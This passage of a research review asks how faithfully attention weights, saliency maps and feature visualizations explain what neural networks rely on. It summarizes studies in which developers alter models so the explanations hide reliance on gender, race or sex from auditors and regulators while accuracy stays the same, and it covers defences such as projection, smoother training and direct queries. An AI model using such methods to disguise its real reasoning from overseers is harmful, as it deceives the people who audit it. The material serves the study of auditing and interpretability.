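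Supporters of Jain and Wallace can conclude that good predictions do not guarantee a particular heat map, even in whole working models. Wiegreffe and Pinter can conclude that ordinary training usually produces attention weights that carry information about which words matter, and that it took a special loss to produce weights that don't. This second conclusion offers little reassurance to a regulator who has to take a company's heat maps on trust, because the company could have used such a loss.

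But neither side had shown that any of the heat maps was wrong, because the altered models may have relied on different words. To settle that, researchers need a way to identify the words a model used that doesn't depend on the heat maps.

### When the important words are known

Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks for which they knew what an accurate classifier had to rely on. In one, they labeled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by the pronouns in them. Without the pronouns, none of their models got more than about 73% right. With the pronouns, an LSTM got 100% right and put 97% of its attention on them. An altered LSTM also got 100% right, but put less than a millionth of one percent of its attention on the pronouns. It must have been using the pronouns, so its attention weights were misleading.

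This is possible because an LSTM mixes information between positions. With the attention on the pronouns set to exactly zero, the altered LSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, because information about the pronouns had already reached the neighboring positions. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a simpler altered model, where each position holds only its own word. An attention weight on an LSTM's output therefore applies to a position, and the information at that position may come from another word.

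They also tested how people read the heat maps. LSTMs were trained to tell physicians from surgeons by their short biographies, using data in which most surgeons were men. The models were about 96% accurate, and about 93% without the gender words, so some of their accuracy came from gender. Three graduate students looked at 50 examples from each of three models: an ordinary one, one altered with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and one that Pruthi and colleagues had altered to give gender words little attention. For each example, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After seeing all 50 examples from a model, they rated from 1 to 4 how much the highlighted words determined its predictions.

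| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Altered with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Altered to give gender words little attention | 0% | 2.67 |

The model altered with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word, and the students gave it the lowest possible rating. They might not have suspected gender bias, but they would not have trusted the heat map. The other altered model still highlighted words like "medicine", and they trusted it almost as much as the ordinary one. Three people are too few to estimate how often auditors would be misled, although these three agreed almost perfectly. The 66% also does not measure accuracy, because nobody knows in how many of those 50 cases gender affected the prediction.

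The problem extends beyond LSTMs. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the occupation task with BERT, a transformer, and lowered its average attention on gender words from 13.9% to 0.01%, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

### A score for faithfulness

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the whole-model test into a score, which they call AtteFa. They train one altered model, divide both distances by their maximum values, and take the ratio:

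AtteFa = min( (TVD/0.5) / (JSD/0.693), 1 )

The maximum TVD is 0.5 here because the calculation counts only one of the two classes. The score is near 0 if attention can change a lot while the predictions barely change, and higher if changing attention disrupts the predictions. Averaged over nine random seeds, LSTMs on IMDb scored 0.08. A classifier that processes each word separately scored 0.38. Across six real datasets, the LSTMs ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 and the word-by-word classifiers from 0.19 to 0.44.

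The original heat map can be correct even when the score is low. Amini and Kosseim also made artificial texts of 50 to 100 words, in which some words expressed a sentiment and every other word was "something". When three quarters or more of the words expressed a sentiment, even the word-by-word classifier scored almost 0. With so many sentiment words available, a model can switch from relying on one set to relying on another, and its heat map can be correct each time.

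Their texts with only one informative word give stronger evidence. The word-by-word classifier scored 0.82 on these, because moving its attention off that word ruined its predictions, while the LSTM scored 0.03. The altered LSTM kept an F1 of 0.947, compared with 0.974 for the original, even though its attention diverged from the original's by 0.693, the maximum possible. At that divergence, the two models' attention barely overlaps, so at least one of them must have put almost no attention on the informative word's position. Yet both must have used the word, because nothing else in the text reveals the answer. At least one of the two heat maps is therefore wrong, which we can tell without knowing how either model works.

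The score covers only yes-or-no classification with a single attention head. Amini and Kosseim note that it would not work properly for models with several heads, because an altered model could merely swap the heads' roles and appear to have moved its attention.

### Attention in transformers

A transformer has many heads in many layers, so there is no single heat map to evaluate as an explanation. But different attention weights can still produce the same output, as they could in Jain and Wallace's experiments. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that a head's attention weights can't always be recovered from its output. Suppose a head produces 64 numbers from a text of 100 tokens. Those numbers and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 give 65 equations for 100 weights, which leaves at least 35 degrees of freedom. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes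 replacing the weights with a version that the output determines uniquely. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, since the head computes one particular set of weights even when others would have given the same output.

Recent research has mostly stopped asking whether attention is an explanation and started comparing it with the effects of interventions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, say that a model relied on a piece of text if removing it makes the model's response much less likely. Averaging the attention over all heads predicts this well for some language models and badly for others. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient and learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples, removing random parts of each text 32 times. The score for a piece of text s is

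score(s) = Σ θₖ × (attention that head k pays to s)

where θₖ is the coefficient for head k. On new texts, these scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model whose average attention was a poor guide. When that model answered a question about the lengths of a football player's field goals, one head attended to the three distances in the article while others attended to apparently unrelated words. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach to estimate which regions of an image a model relies on as it reasons.

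Attention weights contain information about what a classifier relied on, but someone has to calibrate them for each model by removing text from its input. An auditor cannot use the coefficients from one model to interpret the attention weights of a model that someone has since altered.

Changing attention directly can have surprisingly little effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%, expecting this to help the models use earlier text. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model did not improve significantly, and in a third model, OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly canceled out. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but only two seeds support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude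 that average attention mostly describes a computation that happens elsewhere. Their experiment is limited evidence for this because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, and a model may depend on its existing attention to a comma even if increasing that attention does not help.

Two Anthropic studies examine what attention weights don't show. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Its attention weights show that it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that name rather than another word. They broke the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, and found a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed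 this feature from the attention calculation in a small share of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-model version of the mixing in LSTMs. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had copied to the position of the "a", which the heat map doesn't show. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

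Researchers still use attention heat maps. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and offers its attention over the sentences as a partial explanation, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about exclusivity. But it also checks how the predictions change when the most-attended sentences are removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes the same shift in research, from looking at attention patterns to intervening on the heads and measuring the effects. When researchers test an explanation by removing words, the verdict can depend on how they remove them, as Ju and colleagues found with film reviews.

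## Can saliency maps change while predictions stay the same?

Suppose a dataset accidentally contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂, so the two features are equal in every record. Three models use them differently:

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = x₂

h(x) = 5x₁ − 4x₂

On a record with x₁ = x₂ = 2, f, g and h all output 2, and they agree on every other real record. But their gradients, which the simplest saliency maps display, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) respectively. Someone comparing the maps would conclude that f uses only the first feature, g uses only the second, and h uses both in opposite directions.

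All three gradients are correct. Each entry gives the effect of changing one feature while the other is held fixed, but in this data the two features always change together. When both rise by 1, each model's output rises by the sum of its gradient's entries, which is 1 for all three. Training on these records determines only that sum, so any model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits them perfectly. The models are not functionally equivalent, because on a record such as (2, 0) they output 2, 0 and 10. Even a method that satisfies implementation invariance may therefore score them differently.

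Photographs leave much more room for this. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. Most combinations of those values look like static, whereas neighboring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike. Much of a network's gradient may therefore describe its response to changes that would make a photograph look unlike any real one.

Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, still gives the three models different scores in the example. From a baseline of (0, 0) to the record (2, 2), it gives (2, 0) for f, (0, 2) for g and (10, −8) for h, although every point on the path has x₁ = x₂. SHAP assigns credit by comparing a model's outputs with different subsets of features present, so its scores depend on how absent features are filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two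 common choices. One inserts a reference value regardless of the other features, so it queries the models on records like (2, 0). With a reference of 0, it gives the same scores here as integrated gradients. The other averages the output over real inputs that share the features still present. In those inputs, x₂ is 2 whenever x₁ is 2, and vice versa, so if the average output is 0, each feature scores 1 in all three models. This gives x₂ half the credit in f, even though f ignores it.

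Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change which features rank as most important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no importance ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (placing every feature in order) all at once. If two features are interchangeable, a new seed reverses their order half the time. A lender that has to tell applicants why it refused them might name income or debt depending on the seed. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models brings reversals below 1%, but interchangeable features then tie. The average also describes the group of models, while the lender uses only one.

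### Three image networks with altered maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tested whether saliency maps stay the same when someone deliberately changes the network but not the photographs it classifies. They used VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained each one further with an objective that combined accuracy with a term based on the saliency map.

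They examined three kinds of map. SimpleGrad displays the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the units that contributed. Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late layer with the gradient of the score to give a coarse picture of the regions that matter.

Some of the altered networks' maps highlighted the frame of the picture regardless of where the object was. Others' maps gave low scores to the pixels that had originally scored highest. On pictures that combined an elephant with a fire truck, one altered VGG19's maps for "elephant" highlighted the fire truck, though the same change hardly worked on DenseNet121. The changes held across the ImageNet validation set. The original networks' first guess was right for 72% to 76% of these images. Altering the networks lowered that figure by about 2 percentage points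 (3.1 in the worst case) and lowered the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses by about 1 point.

Maps from other methods also changed, but to differing extents. The table covers the networks whose maps moved to the frame. For each method, it gives the share of 10,000 validation images on which the map met the researchers' threshold for having moved. The researchers made all three maps at a late layer.

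| Network | Map used in the objective | Grad-CAM moved | LRP moved | Gradient moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

Different kinds of saliency map disagree even about ordinary networks, so disagreement between them doesn't by itself show an auditor that a network has been altered. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

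The original and altered networks match only loosely, because the comparison is based on accuracy. The altered network may have started relying on different pixels, in which case its new map could be correct. The attention experiments on film reviews left the same question open.

Heo and colleagues checked which pixels mattered to a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps had been altered. They disturbed parts of each image in the order given by a map, most important first, and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they used the original network's map, the altered network deteriorated almost exactly as the original did, so the two seem to rely on similar pixels. When they used the altered map, both networks deteriorated more slowly than with a random order, so the altered map was worse than a random order at identifying the pixels that mattered. Such checks are imperfect, but their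 flaws are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Heo and colleagues describe a regulator who has to approve a model that predicts people's incomes. The regulator can measure the model's accuracy on held-out records, and checks its LRP scores to see whether it uses race or sex. In their experiment on a standard income dataset, both features scored high in the original network. The altered network was about as accurate, but neither feature scored high. A regulator who received only the altered network would not have the original scores for comparison.

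Equal accuracy would not prove that the altered network still used race and sex, because it could have learned to use other features correlated with them. The regulator could investigate without a saliency map by changing the entry for sex in real records and checking whether the predictions change.

### The opposite test

A useful map should also change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing a trained network's weights one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ from the map for a network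 trained on the true labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly differed between networks with and without the hospital-tag shortcut, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Maps from integrated gradients changed in a way that an auditor judging by eye could easily have missed. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had lost its relation to the original almost at once.

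Grad-CAM passed this check, which randomizes the weights to test whether a map misses a real difference, but failed the one that Heo and colleagues devised a year later. Their test checks whether a map shows a false difference, since the network keeps its accuracy and, as far as the pixel check shows, its reliance on particular pixels. A method could pass the randomization test because it is sensitive to everything in the network, including things that don't affect its predictions.

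Failing the randomization test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for trained networks and produced clearly different maps for a random network. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a good map and an edge detector may both outline that object, so the test cannot distinguish them.

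### How much freedom the data leave

In the equal-features example, the data never vary in one direction. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Suppose each input has D values, but the real data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, as all our records lay on a line in a plane. Then for any classifier and any chosen map, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same outputs on the surface and has a gradient close to the chosen map. After rescaling so that every entry lies between −½ and ½, the average squared difference between the gradient and the chosen map is at most d/D.

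The classifier's outputs on the surface determine how fast it changes along the surface, which fixes d components of its gradient. The remaining D − d components point away from the surface and can take any value. If 784-pixel images varied in only 20 independent ways, the bound would be 20/784, or about 0.026.

The theorem assumes that data lie on such a surface, which many researchers accept as roughly true of images but nobody can verify exactly. It also proves only that the second classifier exists, not that a network of ordinary size could compute it. Experiments in the same paper suggest that this is not much of an obstacle. On three datasets of small images, altered networks had maps that closely resembled an arbitrary picture, while their accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Their output probabilities also stayed close to the originals, so these pairs are better matched than those in the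 ImageNet experiment. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can also change while the predictions stay the same.

LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness, even though they need no gradients. Both query a model on many altered versions of an input and summarize how the output changes. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs. Many of the altered versions are as unrealistic as the record (2, 0). *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed on real crime and credit data that both methods can attribute a classifier's decisions to harmless features when it actually decides by race or gender, and that LIME is more vulnerable than SHAP.

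Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues that such results arise because developers train a model to produce certain outputs but then interpret its gradients and features, which those outputs only partly determine. One reader objected in the comments that the models in these experiments agree on nearly all inputs of interest. The reader argued that LIME and gradients measure behavior on inputs nobody cares about, so it is unsurprising that someone can change that behavior unnoticed.

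This is a fair point about the models, but the maps are still misleading if they mostly reflect the network's response to static, because people look at the map of an ordinary photograph to learn how the network handled that photograph. The objection does suggest that a better way to audit such a model is to examine its decisions on real inputs. If a classifier decides by race on real applicants, its decisions about them will show it, whatever LIME reports. Unusual inputs can still cause harm, though, because a backdoor's trigger may be one.

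### Projection and smoother training

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the example with two equal features, the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and projecting the gradient onto that line replaces each entry with the average of the two. The gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all become (½, ½), so the three models get the same map.

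The paper's loan example shows how this can help an auditor. A model gives an applicant's gender a weight of 0.9, income a weight of 0.1, and taxes, which are always 40% of income, a weight of 0. A second model makes the same decisions on every real applicant, but income and taxes dominate its gradient. After projection, both models have a gradient of about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so gender stands out again. Gender keeps its full weight because it isn't tied to the other two features.

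When features are tied, however, projection cannot show which one a model uses. It gives x₂ half the credit in f, just as the second version of SHAP did. Suppose x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is a job title that only women hold in the data. An auditor may want to know which one the model uses, because the two could stop matching when the company hires its first man for that job. The auditor could not find out from the projected map or from the model's outputs on existing data.

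Projection also requires an estimate of the surface on which the data lie. For the simplest image datasets, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbors. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they had to train a separate network, and the whole procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They left larger datasets such as ImageNet as an open challenge. Where they could apply projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked alike again, and projected maps were considerably harder to change, even for someone who targeted them directly.

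Another remedy is to change the training so that the network has less freedom. Suppose training adds a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient, w₁² + w₂². The squared length is 1 for f and g and 41 for h. Among models with w₁ + w₂ = 1, it is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = ½, where it equals ½. That model's plain gradient is (½, ½), the same as the projected gradient. It is now accurate because the model uses both features equally.

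Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, studied this effect in image networks and proved that the less a model's output responds to small random changes away from the data, the more its gradient points along the data. Developers can reduce this sensitivity with a penalty like the one above, or by training on noisy images or on images with small changes chosen to cause errors (*adversarial training*). Moderate amounts of any of these made the networks less sensitive to changes away from the data, while their response to changes along it stayed about the same. Their gradients also looked more like recognizable objects. With too much, the networks stopped responding to real differences between images, and accuracy dropped steeply. Srinivas and colleagues do not have a rigorous explanation of why the training methods have these effects in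 deep networks.

Training that improves saliency maps can also greatly reduce accuracy. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that adversarial training made maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the image, but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps also tended to vary more between images on which the network's outputs were nearly the same. Blurring the network's intermediate activations reduced this variation, and 65 study participants found the resulting maps more trustworthy, but most of the lost accuracy did not return.

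Smoother training is more useful to an honest developer than to an auditor. Someone who wants a misleading map can choose not to use it, and using it may not be enough to prevent one. Heo and colleagues changed the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 while continuing the adversarial training. They had more difficulty with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Shifting those maps by an amount large enough to see lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy by about 10%, which a regulator would almost certainly notice.

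### An impossibility theorem

Even when nobody has altered the model, an attribution score may not give a person the information they want. An applicant who sees that income contributed 0.5 to her loan score will probably assume that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods cannot support this inference in general.

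The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

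The problem appears even with a single feature, income. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 10. By completeness, the score for income is f(10) − f(0). Model A's output rises in a straight line from 0.1 at an income of 0 to 0.6 at 10, and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0.1 at 0 to 0.7 at an income of 8, then falls, passing through 0.6 at 10. Income scores 0.5 in both models, but a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B.

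The general theorem fixes an input, a feature and a small interval around that feature's value, and asks someone to decide between two possible behaviors of the model within the interval, such as rising and falling. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the interval on both sides, and some of the baseline lies out there. A black image is usually far enough from a photograph to qualify.
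- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that show either behavior inside the interval and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule that decides from the scores alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first behavior is the true one, and sensitivity is its chance when the second is. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in the class. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, which already reaches the limit. The proof generalizes models A and B. Whatever the model does near the input, someone can adjust what it does farther away until the feature's score takes any desired value.

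The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. At an income of 10, it is positive for A and negative for B, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always gives the right answer for small enough changes. The theorem is about what happens when one feature changes while all the others stay fixed. The gradients of f, g and h in the earlier example show this correctly, but they mislead someone who wants to know how the models treat real records, in which both features move together.

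Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often the scores mislead in practice, since a worst-case result does not show this and the scores give the right answer for linear models. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image datasets.

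Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. To find out whether a feature matters, an auditor can try random values near the original and check whether the output changes. If the output never changes faster than the feature does, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting that changing a single feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only when an auditor already suspects a particular part of the image.

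## Do feature visualizations and circuits describe how a network handles ordinary inputs?

A saliency map explains a network's response to one photograph, while a feature visualization shows what a single unit responds to in general. Researchers usually create one from random noise. At each of several hundred steps, they calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. In symbols, they look for

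x* = argmax f(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation on the image x.

In this simple form, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained static that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore adjust the image's coarse and fine patterns instead of its separate pixels, which lets them limit the finest patterns. They also shift, rescale or rotate the image a little before each step, so that the procedure strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. The pictures are then easier to read, but they still don't look like photographs, because the procedure optimizes only for activation. It often repeats the same pattern all over the image, and the final activation is usually much higher than any photograph produces.

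### Two altered networks

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They altered two image classifiers so that each processes photographs as before but processes the synthetic images that arise during visualization differently. In the altered Inception-V1, a unit that responds to photographs of feathers can have a visualization of something unrelated, such as the Mona Lisa. In the altered ResNet-50, all 512 units in one layer have nearly identical visualizations.

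The altered networks match the originals closely. Inception-V1's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its top prediction is right, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, and ResNet-50's did not change. Geirhos and colleagues also compared individual predictions on two other sets of photographs, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. NINCO shows objects that belong to none of the classes the networks were trained to recognize. The altered ResNet-50 gave the same prediction as the original for all 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 and all 5,878 in NINCO. The two versions of Inception-V1 agreed on 99.52% of the ImageNet-V2 images and 98.62% of the NINCO images.

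Unlike the altered networks in the saliency experiments, these networks cannot have started to rely on different parts of a photograph, because their original units are still in place and do the same computation on photographs as before. The new visualizations therefore misrepresent how the networks handle photographs.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, report that visualizations can also be changed without changing the network's architecture. In two of their examples, an auditor could have noticed the manipulation by looking at the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly, which still showed what it responded to. The lists of the top 100 photographs before and after the change had a Jaccard similarity (the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.84 in one example and 0.56 in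 the other. This check can fail too, as Geirhos and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers changed the top photographs without changing the visualizations.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such deliberate alterations may be rare, since most developers have good intentions. They treat the altered networks as a proof of concept and a reason to check whether ordinary networks also process photographs and visualizations differently.

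### The path through an unaltered network

If a visualization of a "cat" unit explains how a network recognizes cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as those photographs do, such as units that respond to paws. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered Inception-V1. They made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

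For each layer, they measured how similar two images' activations were with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualization of the same class. They then rescaled the results:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

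Here s_vis is the average correlation between photographs and visualizations, and s_same and s_diff are the averages for pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.40 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.31 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization. The score is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which means that in this layer the visualization resembles a cat photograph only slightly more than an airplane photograph does.

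The score was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, but the low scores extended to middle layers that are thought to respond to parts of objects. The later rise is not very reassuring, because the procedure increases the activation of a unit in the last layer, and the layers just before it have to produce that activation. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

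A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail this check just because they are unusual images. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s_same and s_diff with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. Even in NINCO, two photographs of the same kind of object were much more similar than visualizations were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. So unfamiliar objects alone don't explain the result. Visualizations may still be far more unusual than anything in NINCO, but that would hardly help someone who wants to use them to understand how the network processes photographs.

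The check addresses part of the objection that deliberate alteration is rare. Nobody had altered this network, yet its activations for visualizations and for photographs differed through most of its layers. But the check does not establish that an ordinary network's visualizations show the wrong thing, as the altered networks' did. The correlation includes every activation in a layer, up to about 800,000, and many of these may have little effect on the "cat" unit. A visualization could activate the few units that matter for cats and differ from photographs in most of the others. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which comes from one network, one visualization method and units in one layer.

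Passing the check would not prove much either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, but it could mislead people into thinking the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real photographs as well.

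### Pictures that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the path check with a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. It looks for the image x that maximizes

f(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the list of activations in an earlier layer and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes moving away from the photograph's activations. If λ is 0, the image drifts toward an ordinary visualization, and if λ is very large, it barely changes.

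The paper repeats the path check with a different correlation measure and confirms that ordinary visualizations do badly. The activations of its own images were more similar to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to each other. This is partly because the penalty directly rewards activations like a photograph's.

The new images can still mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed considerably, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in it. They suggest using an attribution map to cover the irrelevant parts of the picture, but then the result also depends on whether that map is right. Accentuated images also helped people only a little in predicting which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people were right 50.3%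 of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with photographs that strongly activate the unit, and 58.4% with accentuated images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, such as photographs of the class being visualized, instead of maximizing an activation. This discourages repeated patterns, which would produce too many high activations. ResNet-50 assigned 99.90% of the resulting pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.43% and 21.30% for two methods that maximize activation. Those two methods raise the intended class's score, but the patterns they add often raise another class's score even more. Participants in a 58-person study also found the VITAL pictures easier to recognize.

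However, a picture that matches photographs of cows on grass will probably contain grass whether or not the unit responds to it. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. Heo and colleagues altered networks in ways that changed the maps from that method but had little effect on accuracy, so a VITAL picture of such a network could also be wrong.

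### What the strongest response leaves open

Even a perfect search for the strongest response would leave out much of what a unit does. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colors are reversed. Their visualizations are therefore identical. But if both pixels are white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

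Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that someone has the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and the exact activation for each. This person can use any rule to predict the unit's activation on other images. One simple rule is to always guess the midpoint between the two activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range:

(f_max − f_min) / 2

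The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, some other function of the same kind has the same visualizations, but the rule's prediction for that function is wrong by at least half the range on some image. So no rule is guaranteed even to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, whose graphs curve upward like a bowl, the guaranteed error might shrink to a quarter of the range but no further. Perfect prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in a single input, which two points determine. It also helps to know a limit on how quickly the activation can change between similar images, if that limit is low enough.

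This is a worst-case result, like the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on attribution scores. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people used visualizations to pick the photograph that strongly activated a unit. They did better than chance, though real photographs helped them more than visualizations did. So visualizations of ordinary units carry some information, but someone looking at a new unit can't know in advance whether its visualization is misleading.

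The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found weak support for this in 84 units of Inception-V1. People tended to understand a unit better when the gradient's direction was steadier during the first steps of visualization (a correlation of magnitude 0.36). But a measure of the whole path's straightness was unrelated to how well people understood the unit.

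### Circuits in image networks

A circuit adds information about how a unit gets its activation from earlier layers. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) tested whether this information makes the explanation harder to change. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an older image classifier that gets 56.52% of ImageNet images right.

To find a circuit, they chose a channel, which is a group of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. They then scored every filter (a small grid of weights) in the network up to that channel:

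score = average of |w × ∂f/∂w|

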